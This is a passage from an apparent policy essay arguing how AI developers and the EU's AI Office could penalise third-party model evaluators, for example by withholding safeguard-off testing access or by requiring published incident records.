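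There are also few evaluators to choose from. Websites that could no longer use Entrust could buy certificates from another supplier, but a developer that dropped Irregular might struggle to find another contractor that could run thousands of cyber simulations in three days. A threat to drop an evaluator isn't credible if it would leave models untested, so smaller penalties would be more useful. For example, a developer could bar an evaluator from testing models with their safeguards off until the evaluator had closed its overdue tickets.

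Someone other than the developers would have to decide when an evaluator had failed. The EU's AI Office is one candidate, because developers who have signed the code of practice need outside evaluators whose work the Office will accept. The Office could refuse to count tests by an evaluator that hasn't published a record of its incidents. Evaluators with no incidents to report would then also have a reason to search their transcripts and publish the result.
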